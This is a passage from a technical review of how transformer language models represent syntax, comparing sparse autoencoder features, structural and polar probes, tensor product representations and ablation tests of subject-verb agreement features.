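Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the feature strengths at two tokens of the same sequence, *g* is the rest of the model, which turns feature strengths into scores for the next token, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the strengths are halfway between those of the two tokens, the scores should also be halfway between. With this term, the SAE learned features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that did affect the output. For example, turning up the adjective feature made the model generate more nouns, but large changes also made many sentences ungrammatical.

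The method worked only for word classes from which the model could predict the next word class without using a grammatical relation. In this grammar, an adjective is always followed by a noun, but what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. Menon and colleagues suggest that the method has this limit because the new term rewards roughly linear effects, while models handle relations through attention, which is highly nonlinear.

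Later experiments on natural language have found structural features with clearer effects. Given "After the politician signed the bill", Pythia-70M normally favours a comma next over "was". The comma fits a reading in which "the bill" is the object of "signed". Hanna and Mueller strengthened features for subjects at "bill", turned off those for objects and adjusted those for the ends of clauses. This reversed the preference, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. They changed several groups at once, so the result doesn't show what any single feature contributed.

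The two studies' results differ partly because they chose features differently. Menon and colleagues looked for features that correlated with the grammar and then tested their effects, whereas Hanna and Mueller started with features that seemed to affect the output and then interpreted them. Many structural features may therefore have little effect, while a few have a large one.

The effect may also depend on the task. When Gemma 2 2B answered questions about garden path sentences, it used almost none of the features that influenced its predictions on the same kinds of sentences.

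### Probing results for words and structure

*The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review by Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), covers 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models that had appeared by the end of July 2025. Of 147 studies with probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and success did not differ substantially between phenomena, including word classes and hierarchical structure. However, the review classifies each study only as successful, mixed or unsuccessful, so a probe with 97% accuracy for word classes and one with 80% for phrases could both count as successes. Publication bias may also have raised the success rate.

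Graichen and colleagues did find a difference in behaviour. They analysed 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies covering 113 languages. After accounting for model type and the resources available for each language, they found above-average accuracy for word classes and agreement, and below-average accuracy for hierarchical structure. They regard this mismatch as further support for the view that a successful probe is weak evidence of how well a model uses the information. Only 19% of the studies in the review used interventions, which could test this directly.

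### The missing treebank comparison

None of this work compares SAE features with the relations or phrases of a whole treebank, and no such comparison seems to have been published yet. Bondielli and colleagues leave dependency relations to future work. But they have published their feature activations for GUM, which has a UD relation for every word, so a first comparison could be made without running the model again. Their activations come from layer 30, close to the output, but the probing studies in the review most often found syntactic information easiest to recover in the middle layers. A full study should therefore include several layers.

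Testing whether features match dependency relations would need stricter controls than testing whether they match parts of speech, because a word's part-of-speech tag often determines its relation. A feature that is active on determiners would match the relation "det" almost as well as the tag DET. Nouns are a better test because they can have different relations. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", "keys" is the subject and "cabinet" modifies "keys". A feature should count as matching a relation only if it predicts the relation better than the word and its tag do.

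Position is another possible confound. English subjects usually come early, so a feature for the first noun in a sentence would match many of them. Sentences such as "In the cabinet, the keys rusted" would distinguish this feature from a subject feature, because the first noun, "cabinet", isn't the subject.

Because the model hasn't seen the words that come later, researchers could have it continue each partial sentence many times and run a parser on the results. If "the song" becomes a subject in 30 of 100 continuations, the target at "song" would be 0.3. They should also measure features at the later word of each pair, the first point at which the model has processed both words. At "keys", a feature can represent only the expectation of a subject, but at "old" it could represent that the subject was "keys". *Structural probes*, which look for whole trees in the geometry of the vectors,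 start from such pairs of words.

Researchers would need to score features separately for phrase starts, ends and depth. Many English noun phrases begin with a determiner, so researchers could easily mistake a determiner feature for one that marks the start of a noun phrase. Sentences such as "Old keys rust", where the noun phrase starts without a determiner, would distinguish the two.

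## Syntax trees as geometry or as sparse directions

Researchers who search for a feature that fires on subjects assume that the model marks subjects with a fixed direction in its activation space. Alternatively, the model may encode the syntactic tree in the distances between word vectors. It could then represent the whole tree of "The keys to the cabinet are old" without a feature for subjects or for any other relation.

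### Distances that follow the tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested this idea with a structural probe. They measured how far apart two words are in a dependency tree by counting the links on the path between them. In the UD tree of the example, "keys" is one link from "old" and "cabinet" is two. The probe multiplies each word's activation vector *h* by a matrix *B*, and training adjusts *B* until the squared distances between the resulting points are close to the path lengths:

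$$d(w_i, w_j) \approx \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert_2^2$$

The same matrix has to work for every sentence. It can discard whatever in the vectors has nothing to do with syntax.

Suppose *B* puts "old" at (0, 0), "keys" at (1, 0) and "cabinet" at (1, 1). The squared distance is 1 between "old" and "keys", 1 between "keys" and "cabinet", and 2 between "old" and "cabinet", as in the tree. The ordinary distance between "old" and "cabinet" is only about 1.41. Squared distances can fit any tree if there are enough dimensions. If each link has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem two words *n* links apart have a squared distance of *n*.

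To recover the tree, the probe links the closest words first and skips any link that would close a loop. The distances don't show which of two linked words is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix that makes the squared length of each word's vector match the word's depth below the root. In the example, the squared lengths already match the depths, which are 0 for "old", 1 for "keys" and 2 for "cabinet".

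Hewitt and Manning found matrices of both kinds for ELMo and BERT, but not for simpler baseline vectors. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank. Their best probes recovered 81.5% of the links with BERT's vectors and 77.6% with GPT-2's. Although GPT-2 processes text from left to right, the probe can recover links because it compares both words' vectors, and the later word's vector can contain the information about the link.

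The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates the method with subject-verb agreement. The probe still placed a singular subject close to its verb as more plural nouns came between them. This mostly held even when the verb was wrongly plural, so the probe probably wasn't just pairing words that agree in number. The probe's trees also contained wrong links, including some from "the" to a verb.

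### The same tree in different directions

Distances don't change if all the points rotate together. If the three points in the example turn by 45 degrees, "old" stays at (0, 0), "keys" moves to (0.71, 0.71) and "cabinet" moves to (0, 1.41). The squared distances are still 1, 1 and 2, and the squared lengths are still 0, 1 and 2.

An SAE feature, however, responds to a fixed direction. Suppose a feature fires on points whose first coordinate is above 0.9. It fires on "keys" and "cabinet" before the rotation and on neither afterwards. If the model used a different rotation for each sentence, the structural probe could recover every tree even though no feature consistently fired on subjects.

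A model could in principle use such a code. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes BERT's attention as roughly approximating a radial basis function kernel, which measures similarity using only the distance between two vectors. It also finds that syntactic information in BERT is more accessible with this kernel than with a linear map. But neither result shows that the directions vary from sentence to sentence, and there is good evidence that they don't vary freely.

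### Directions for types of relation

The first evidence came from multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) showed that structural probes also recover tree distances in languages other than English, and that the languages share roughly the same subspaces. It also found, without using relation labels, that the model's representations of relations form clusters that largely agree with UD's categories, which would be unlikely under arbitrary rotations.

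Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, tested directions explicitly. A structural probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because "cat" and "mouse" are each one link from "chases" in both. Their polar probe therefore also uses the direction of each link. It subtracts one word's vector from the other's to get a link vector *s*, and training adds a second goal to the structural probe's:

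$$\mathcal{L}_A = \text{average of } \big(\cos(Bs, Bs') - \mathbb{1}[\text{same type}]\big)^2$$

The last term is 1 if the links *s* and *s′* have the same relation type and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest when all subject links point the same way and are at right angles to object links, determiner links and so on. To classify a new link, the probe compares it with the average link of each type. A link that points opposite to one of these averages has that type, but with head and dependent reversed.

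They trained the probe on the English Web Treebank, a UD corpus, and tested it on layer 16 of BERT-large and two left-to-right models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Two links of the same type were more closely aligned than two links of different types 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the structural probe and 50% (chance) for a polar probe on a model with random weights. The probe correctly identified the pair of words, the head and the label for 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama and 60.6% in Mistral. It worked best with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the models' vectors have.

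The vectors reached 80% on the alignment test without a probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that this is because words with the same part of speech lie close together. If all determiners were near one point and all nouns near another, every link between a determiner and its noun would point in roughly the same direction, whether or not the model represented the relation itself. Telling subjects from objects is a harder test because both are usually nouns linked to a verb. The probe separates these two clearly in a figure that covers three relations, but the averages above don't show how much of the total comes from easier relations.

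A perfect polar code is also impossible for many trees. In "old rusty keys", both adjectives modify "keys". If their links had the same direction and length, the adjectives would be at the same point, with a squared distance of 0 instead of 2. In "the keys to the cabinet in the hall", "cabinet" modifies "keys" and "hall" modifies "cabinet". If both links had the direction (0, 1), the squared distance from "keys" to "hall" would be 4 instead of 2. Either the directions for one relation vary from link to link, or some distances are wrong.

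Even a good polar code doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder will have a feature for subjects. The probe uses the difference between two words' vectors, but a feature is computed from only one vector. If "keys" has the value 5 along the subject direction and "old" has 4, the difference is 1. In another sentence the values could be 2 and 1, which also differ by 1. A feature with a threshold of 3 would fire on both words in the first sentence and on neither in the second.

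### Which relations the probe recovers

Vigneaux and colleagues scored structural probes separately for 42 relations, using an older set of labels than UD's. They tested BERT, two newer models of the same kind, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. The probe itself never received the labels. Recovery varied widely in BERT:

| Relation | Example of linked words | Links in the test | Distance within which 90% of links fall | Recovery |
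|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression | "up" and "to" in "up to 40 cookies" | 51 | 1 (adjacent) | Among the highest |
| Passive auxiliary | "was" and "eaten" | 286 | 2 | Among the highest |
| Copula | "are" and "old" | 330 | 4 | Fairly high |
| Relative clause | "keys" and "rusted" in "keys that rusted" | 290 | 9 | Fairly low |
| Coordination | "keys" and "locks" in "keys and locks" | 1,009 | 13 | Fairly low |
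| Adverbial clause | "failed" and "broke" in "it failed because the key broke" | 293 | 17 | Among the lowest |

Frequency doesn't explain the ranking, since passive auxiliaries and adverbial clauses are about equally common. Distance explains much more, because recovery falls steeply over the first few words and then levels off. But distance had almost no effect on the recovery of clauses such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", even though they can be far from the verb they depend on.

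The other main factor is how varied the head words of a relation are. Vigneaux and colleagues measured this with a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 \sum_y Z_{x,y}\, p(y)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is how often the word *x* is the head, and *Z* is the similarity of two words, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Two equally common heads give an entropy of 1 bit if they are unrelated, but only about 0.42 bits if their similarity is 0.5. In a regression on BERT's results, each additional bit lowered recovery by about 8 percentage points, and doubling the typical distance lowered it by about 17. These two factors and the spread of distances together explained 74% of the variation between relations. The variety of the dependent words had no comparable effect.

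The same pattern appeared in all five models, but not in a model that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. In that model, the best probe recovered only 9.3% of links, and distance no longer mattered. The pattern therefore isn't an artefact of the treebank or the scoring.

Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that the models represent relations less abstractly than a linguist does. A fully abstract representation would place a subject at the same distance from any verb. Alternatively, the model may represent the relation equally well with varied heads, but a single linear map may have more trouble removing the differences between words. Either way, word identity still affects the geometric probe. The relations it recovers best include fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries, which a handful of lexical features could also cover. Vigneaux and colleagues acknowledge that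 nobody has shown that the models use the structure these probes detect.

### Words bound to roles

Another proposal combines words and grammatical roles by multiplication. In Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, the formalism is the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky developed long before current language models. Every word, or filler, has a vector *f*, and every role, such as subject or object, has a vector *r*. The representation of a sentence is the sum of their products:

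$$E = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, which multiplies every number in *f* by every number in *r* and arranges the results in a matrix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "actor" is (1, 0) and "chef" is (0.6, 0.8), and that the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two possible sentences are

$$\text{actor sees chef: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{chef sees actor: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 1 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

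The first column contains the subject and the second contains the object. If the model only added up the word vectors, both sentences would have the same vector, (1.6, 0.8).

To recover the subject, one multiplies the matrix by a vector *u* that picks out the subject role, here (1, 0). Multiplying the result by the vector for "actor" then gives a score for "actor as subject":

$$z = f_{\text{actor}}^{\top} E\, u_{\text{subject}}$$

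The score is 1 for the first sentence and 0.6 for the second, where the subject is the similar word "chef". Every step is linear, so the calculation fits into one row of an SAE's encoder. Zhang and McCoy used this to construct an SAE without the usual training, with one feature for each word-role pair.

They tested the idea on 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The constructed SAE has 159 features: one for each occupation as subject, one for each occupation as object and one for each verb. The vectors came from three sentence embedding models and three ordinary language models. For the language models, they took the vector at the full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence.

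Before constructing the SAE, they had to learn the filler and role vectors, along with a linear map from the matrix *E* to the model's own vectors. This approximation explained 90% to 94% of the variation in the embedding models and 64% to 74% in the language models. They then compared the constructed SAE with a TopK SAE and with a supervised SAE, which they trained to have one feature for each of the 159 pairs:

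| Model | TopK: variation rebuilt | TopK: quality | Supervised: variation rebuilt | Supervised: quality | Constructed: variation rebuilt | Constructed: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 98.0% | 72.5% | 96.8% | 100.0% | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 98.9% | 92.6% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.9% | 80.8% | 96.5% | 99.4% | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 94.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 94.9% |
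| OLMo-2-13B | 98.4% | 94.0% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

Quality is the probability that a feature is stronger on a sentence that has its word in its role than on one that doesn't, so chance level is 50%. The TopK features had no assigned word-role pairs, so Zhang and McCoy gave each one the pair it matched best on the training sentences.

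The constructed SAE did nearly as well as the trained ones, but these scores don't measure sparsity. As the "chef" example shows, a feature can have high quality and still be active on similar words, so the decoder could be combining many weak activations. This may also be how the constructed SAE for Qwen3-8B rebuilt 99.3% of the variation even though the underlying approximation explained only 71%.

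Their best evidence for shared role vectors comes from noun-role pairs that they left out of training. They removed seven nouns from subject position and seven others from object position, then predicted the embeddings of sentences containing these pairs. The approximation explained 95.1% of the variation in those embeddings, compared with 97.3% for new sentences with familiar pairs. To predict "professor" as a subject, it had to combine what it had learned about "professor" as an object with what it had learned about other subjects, which would be impossible if it had stored only a list of unrelated pairs.

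They also changed the models' activations to test whether the models use these representations. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the expected next word is "actor". Adding the calculated difference between "linguist" and "actor" as subjects had almost the same effect as copying activations from a sentence about a linguist (correlation above 0.999). But the test changed only the noun and always kept it as the subject, so one vector per noun would have been enough to produce this result.

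The main limit is that every sentence has the same form. The subject is always the second word and the object always the last, so the "subject" vector could just as well represent "second word". Adding passives such as "the chef will be seen by the actor" to the training sentences would separate the two. Zhang and McCoy chose the fixed form to know which properties to expect, and they leave syntactic trees to future work. They also studied one vector per sentence, while a treebank comparison needs one for each word.

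### Features that only look lexical

If the account is right, an SAE can make a shared role look like a collection of unrelated words. Compared with a treebank, a feature for "actor as subject" would have perfect precision for subjects, but with 77 equally common nouns its recall would be 1/77 and its F1 about 0.03. A researcher would find 77 narrow features and conclude that the model has no general representation of subjects, although all 77 contain the same role vector.

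A general subject feature is still possible, because nouns probably have something in common. Suppose that each noun's vector is *n* + *w*, where *n* is common to all nouns and *w* is specific to the word. As a subject, it contributes

$$(n + w) \otimes r = n \otimes r + w \otimes r$$

The first term is the same for every noun in subject position, so one feature could represent it. But as with determiners and the word "the", a single merged feature has a lower penalty than two separate ones. SAE training could therefore favour 77 merged features over a general one, even though the general direction exists.

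Using a separate SAE feature for each pair of word and role would be a poor use of the dictionary. With 20,000 words and 42 roles, there are 840,000 possible pairs but only 20,042 word and role vectors. An SAE would at best have features for common pairs, so a word that is rarely a subject might have no feature for that role.

There is a way to detect the shared structure in the features themselves. The similarity of two products is the similarity of the fillers times the similarity of the roles:

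$$(f \otimes r) \cdot (f' \otimes r') = (f \cdot f')\,(r \cdot r')$$

If "actor" and "chef" have a similarity of 0.6, their features as subjects should have a similarity of 0.6, and so should their features as objects. The linear map to the model's vectors can distort these values, so researchers would have to estimate the map first. If the pattern held across many nouns and roles, the features would only appear to be lexical.

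### What each type of SAE can detect

The type of SAE also limits which categories a feature can match. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the set of activation vectors on which a feature fires. This set is everything on one side of a flat boundary in a ReLU SAE, and also in a JumpReLU SAE, where a feature fires only above a learned threshold. In a TopK SAE, the boundaries between features depend mainly on the angles between vectors.

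They compare these designs on two properties that some concepts seem to have. A concept may not be separable from others by a flat boundary, and different concepts may need different numbers of dimensions:

| SAE | Concepts without a flat boundary | Concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | No | Yes |
| TopK | Yes, if they differ in angle | No |

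TopK has trouble with the second property because it activates the same number of features for every token. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both properties, and report that it identifies concepts the other types miss.

This matters for parts of speech because each may form a cluster with others on several sides. Suppose that pronouns have values from 0 to 1 along some direction, determiners from 1 to 2 and numerals from 2 to 3. No single ReLU feature along this direction can fire on determiners alone. But if one feature fires above 1 and another above 2, determiners are the tokens on which only the first fires. A probe can identify them by giving the second feature a negative weight. The coverage measure of Bondielli and colleagues uses only features with positive weights, so it would count the first feature but not the second. A TopK SAE might not do better,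 since these clusters may differ in distance from the centre rather than in angle.

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no single type of SAE is best for all concepts. So if one type has no feature for a part of speech, that is weak evidence that the model has no cluster for that part of speech.

### When both accounts are true

Tree distances and sparse features are compatible. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each link in the tree, and that the feature fires with strength 1 on the dependent word and everything below it. For "The keys to the cabinet are old", the features would fire like this:

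| Word | Feature for "The keys to the cabinet" | Feature for "to the cabinet" | Separate feature for the word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| keys | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cabinet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| old | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column stands for four different features. "Cabinet" and "are" differ on three features (the two for phrases and the one for "are") and are three links apart in the tree. The two counts match for every pair of words, because a link lies on the path between two words exactly when only one of them is below it. If the features' directions are at right angles, the squared distances equal the path lengths, and a structural probe would recover the tree perfectly.

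The success of structural probes is therefore not evidence against sparse features. The example also suggests looking for features that fire on whole phrases. The first feature in the table would have a precision of 0.2 for the UD relation "nsubj", which labels only "keys", but it would match the subject noun phrase exactly. A left-to-right model could only approximate this pattern.

To test whether a model uses distances or fixed directions, researchers could apply the same rotation to every word's vector in a sentence, within the probe's subspace. This changes the directions but keeps the distances between words the same. If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", that would support the distance account. If it no longer did, fixed directions would be more likely, provided that equally large rotations in other subspaces had less effect on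 these probabilities.

Researchers could also apply a structural probe to an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original vectors. If the probe recovered far fewer links, the SAE would have lost part of the tree. If it recovered about as many, researchers could remove features one group at a time. A large drop in recovered links after removing a few phrase or relation features would favour sparse directions. A slow decline over thousands of features would suggest that the tree is spread across the dictionary, so no small set of features would match it.

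## Minimal-pair tests of what grammatical features do

A feature can match a treebank category without affecting the model's output. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia-70M has more features that mark plural nouns than features that influence the verb. The plural features that don't influence the verb may duplicate information that later layers take from elsewhere, or they may matter for a different task, such as predicting pronouns. An F1 score can't separate these cases because it depends only on when a feature fires.

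A test with minimal pairs usually has four steps:

1. Choose candidate features on one set of minimal pairs, for example those whose strength differs most between the two sentences.
2. Change the strengths of these features while the model processes a new set of pairs.
3. Measure how much the model's preference for the grammatical form changes.
4. Make the same change to random features and compare the effects.

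The new pairs help exclude features that separated the first set only by chance. The random features show how much an arbitrary disturbance to the model would change the preference.

Researchers commonly change a feature in two ways. Ablation sets it to zero to test whether the model's behavior depends on it. Swapping, also called activation patching, sets it to the strength it has in a contrasting sentence. Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 on "keys" and 0 on "key". If the model uses the feature for agreement, changing 3 to 0 in "The keys to the cabinet" should make "is" more likely, and changing 0 to 3 in "The key to the cabinet" should make "are" more likely. The first swap is the same as an ablation, but the second tests whether the feature is enough to produce the plural verb.

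### A search for violation detectors

Hardy and Padó used ablation to look for features that fire on ungrammatical sentences and lower their probability. They assumed that a sentence's probability depends on its message and on whether it is grammatical. The two sentences of a minimal pair have nearly the same message, so a feature for grammatical violations should fire only on the ungrammatical one.

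They tested GPT-2, three Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters and two Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 9 billion. The models favoured the grammatical sentence in 74% to 80% of BLiMP's pairs. For each model, Hardy and Padó used public SAEs at four depths and gave every feature *j* a sensitivity score:

$$\Phi_j = \text{average over pairs and tokens of } \left(z_{j,\mathrm{bad}} - z_{j,\mathrm{good}}\right)$$

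Here *z* is the feature's strength in the ungrammatical or the grammatical sentence. They set the features with the highest scores to zero, one layer at a time, and compared the effect with that of equally many random features. In the detailed results for GPT-2, they removed 15 features at once. A group of features counted as a violation detector only if it met three criteria in the same layer:

- **Effect on bad sentences:** ablation makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than ablating random features.
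- **Stability of good sentences:** the log probability of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05, and no differently than with random features.
- **Preference for bad sentences:** ablation favours the ungrammatical sentence over the grammatical one, again more than random features do.

The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion, counting only those that also passed the statistical tests:

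| Criterion | GPT-2 | Gemma 270M | Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B | Qwen 2B | Qwen 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on bad sentences | 9 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Stability of good sentences | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Preference for bad sentences | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| All three in one layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon met all three criteria. Hardy and Padó don't name the phenomenon, and it is missing from their detailed results for GPT-2, where no phenomenon met the stability criterion. They explain that they chose the layers differently for those results. But they chose the layer that met the most criteria, so the results should have included the successful case. They also found no features common to all 13 phenomena.

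The detailed results show why most phenomena failed. These are the average changes in log probability for three of them:

| Phenomenon | Bad sentences | Good sentences | Bad sentences, random features | Good sentences, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.19 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Agreement of reflexives and other anaphors | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

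For subject-verb agreement, the ablation made ungrammatical sentences about 30% more probable and grammatical ones about 26% more probable, so the preference margin *M* shrank by only 0.03. Ablating a true violation detector would not have changed the probability of the grammatical sentences. Hardy and Padó conclude that the chosen features often carry information about general fluency.

Determiner-noun agreement came closer. Ablating its features raised the log probability of errors like "these key" four times as much as that of the correct versions. The change on correct sentences was just under the 0.05 limit, but it differed significantly from the change with random features, so the result failed the stability criterion.

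It also failed the preference criterion, but this may be due to the formula. The description refers to a difference between two changes, whereas the formula measures the preference that remains after the ablation:

$$\log P'(x_{\mathrm{bad}}) - \log P'(x_{\mathrm{good}}) > 0$$

*P′* is the probability after the ablation, so the model must end up favouring the ungrammatical sentence on average. For determiner-noun agreement, the published figures imply that this value rose from about −0.66 to −0.52. The result differed significantly from the result with random features, but it was still negative and so didn't meet the criterion. For sentences with words like "ever", the value was already positive before the ablation, at about 3.8. The criterion depends heavily on which sentences were more probable to begin with, and the change in *M* would be a better measure.

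### Why a missing detector leaves category features open

Hardy and Padó suggest that the sensitivity score may have missed the right features, that the SAEs may have absorbed them into other features, or that the relevant features may be spread over several layers.

The score could easily have ranked the wrong features highest because it doesn't reflect how strongly they fire on grammatical sentences. For example, a feature A with an average strength of 10.5 on ungrammatical sentences and 10.0 on grammatical ones would score 0.5, while a feature B with averages of 0.4 and 0 would score 0.4. Setting A to zero would remove an average of 10 units from the grammatical sentences, while removing B wouldn't affect them. Hardy and Padó repeated the test with only the top feature and still found that grammatical sentences usually changed. This makes it less likely that the number of features caused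 the problem, but a single feature like A would produce the same result.

One could test whether absorption is responsible by training a probe for violations on the original activation vectors and removing the direction it finds. If removing that direction met the criteria but no group of features did when ablated, the SAE would be the likely cause. If the features are spread over several layers, ablating them in all four layers at once should have a more selective effect than ablating them in any single layer.

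Timing is also a problem because, in a left-to-right model, the probability of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" depends on vectors that are identical in both sentences of the pair. A feature that fires at "is" because the verb is wrong can't lower the probability of "is" itself, only change the probabilities of later words, such as "old". Even a perfect violation detector might therefore have little effect on the sentence's total probability, particularly if the error is near the end.

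A model can also avoid errors without a feature that detects them. A feature for the plural subject can make "are" more likely than "is" before either verb appears. The sensitivity score would tend to exclude such features. Suppose 50 of 100 pairs have plural subjects and 50 have singular ones, and a feature fires with strength 2 on every plural verb. It fires in the good sentence of 50 pairs and in the bad sentence of the other 50, so the differences cancel and its score is zero. A violation detector would fire in all 100 bad sentences. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about whether models use features for grammatical categories such as number.

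### Plural features and the verb

The evidence for such features is much better in subject-verb agreement. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks, Rager and colleagues, traced agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M and found two pathways. In one, features detect the main subject's number and then promote matching verbs. Many of the same features were involved in agreement across a prepositional phrase, so the model handles the two constructions in a largely similar way.

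Solinsky and Pakhomov followed this work with a closer study of number. They used pairs in which only the subject's number differs, mainly in three constructions:

| Construction | Example | Verb has to agree with |
|---|---|---|
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The men in the park" | "men" |
| Across a relative clause | "The men that the dog sees" | "men" |
| Inside a relative clause | "The men that the dog" | "dog" |

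They compared the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs, rather than only "is" and "are", because a feature might affect those two for reasons unrelated to number, such as whether a progressive form follows. Their score *B* combines the logarithms of the probability ratios, and a high value means a preference for singular verbs. It gives less weight to verbs the model is unlikely to produce, and it penalises changes that make verbs in general more or less likely.

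To measure the effect of removing a plural feature, they gave it the strength it has in the singular sentence and calculated how much of the difference in *B* this removed:

$$\text{removal effect} = \frac{B_{\mathrm{swapped}} - B_{\mathrm{plural}}}{B_{\mathrm{singular}} - B_{\mathrm{plural}}}$$

Suppose *B* is 2 for "The man in the park" and −1 for "The men in the park". If removing one plural feature from "men" raises *B* from −1 to 0.5, the removal effect is 1.5/3, or 0.5. The insertion effect is calculated the same way, but by adding the feature to "man" and measuring how far *B* moves towards its value for "men".

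The table shows one leading plural feature from each model. It also includes the larger models Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on which Solinsky and Pakhomov repeated the experiment:

| Model | Construction | Removal effect | Insertion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M | Across a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | Inside a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
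| Gemma 2 2B | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Across a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Inside a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Across a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Inside a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

A single feature can therefore account for a large part of the choice between singular and plural verbs. In Gemma, removing one such feature from the subject of the relative clause moved the preference slightly past its normal value for a singular subject. The swaps used feature strengths that occur in ordinary sentences, whereas the translation experiments of Brinkmann and colleagues used very high ones.

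However, these plural features are only partly structural. In Pythia, eight features had a removal effect of at least 0.2 across a relative clause, and they favoured different kinds of nouns. One fired most strongly on words for people and organisations, such as "teachers" and "companies", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words connected with art, religion and communication. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some features that belong together. The larger models had at most three such features per construction, and one of them was the strongest in all three constructions.

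The eight removal effects in Pythia add up to 3.6, so they overlap. Removing one of the strongest features closed more than half of the difference between singular and plural, while adding it closed at most about a quarter. This may be because the model needs several plural features together to favour a plural verb. If so, a test that changes only one feature would underestimate the group's effect.

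### One-sided coding of number

In Pythia, Solinsky and Pakhomov found singular noun features only in a set of longer sentences. In the initial word vectors of the three models, only one feature for the singular affected the verb. This feature, found in Llama, had an effect of 0.32 in both directions and passed their threshold only inside relative clauses.

Pythia has a feature that promotes singular verb forms such as "is" and "includes". It seems to be active by default, and plural subjects influence the verb mainly by suppressing this feature. Pythia also has features that promote plural verbs, but they were less important. One of them also promotes Portuguese "são" and French "sont", which mean "are", and Italian "hanno", which means "have".

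Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude from these results that number is privative, with only the plural marked. But an SAE could make a two-sided code look one-sided. Suppose singular nouns have the value −1 along some direction and plural nouns have +1. If the SAE's learned offset is −1 along that direction, singular nouns need no active feature, while plural nouns need one with a strength of 2. If singular nouns are more common, sparsity favours this solution. Plural features without singular counterparts are therefore weak evidence about how the model itself encodes number.

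The difference between removing and adding the plural is better evidence for a one-sided code. In Pythia and Gemma, removing it had the larger effect, which would be surprising if singular and plural were simply opposites. In Llama, adding the leading plural feature had the larger effect in all three constructions, so the one-sided code is better supported in Pythia and Gemma than in Llama.

### Features without effects and effects without features

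Some of Pythia's features for plural nouns don't affect the verb, as mentioned above, but a feature can also affect the verb without tracking its subject. When Solinsky and Pakhomov turned up one feature in the fifth layer at the end of "The men that the dog sees", it strongly promoted plural verbs. In normal operation, however, its strength followed the grammatical number of "dog" instead of "men", so Pythia doesn't use it for agreement across such a clause. To count as part of the mechanism, a feature should have the right effect when researchers change it, and its strength should differ clearly between sentences with singular and plural subjects when they don't.

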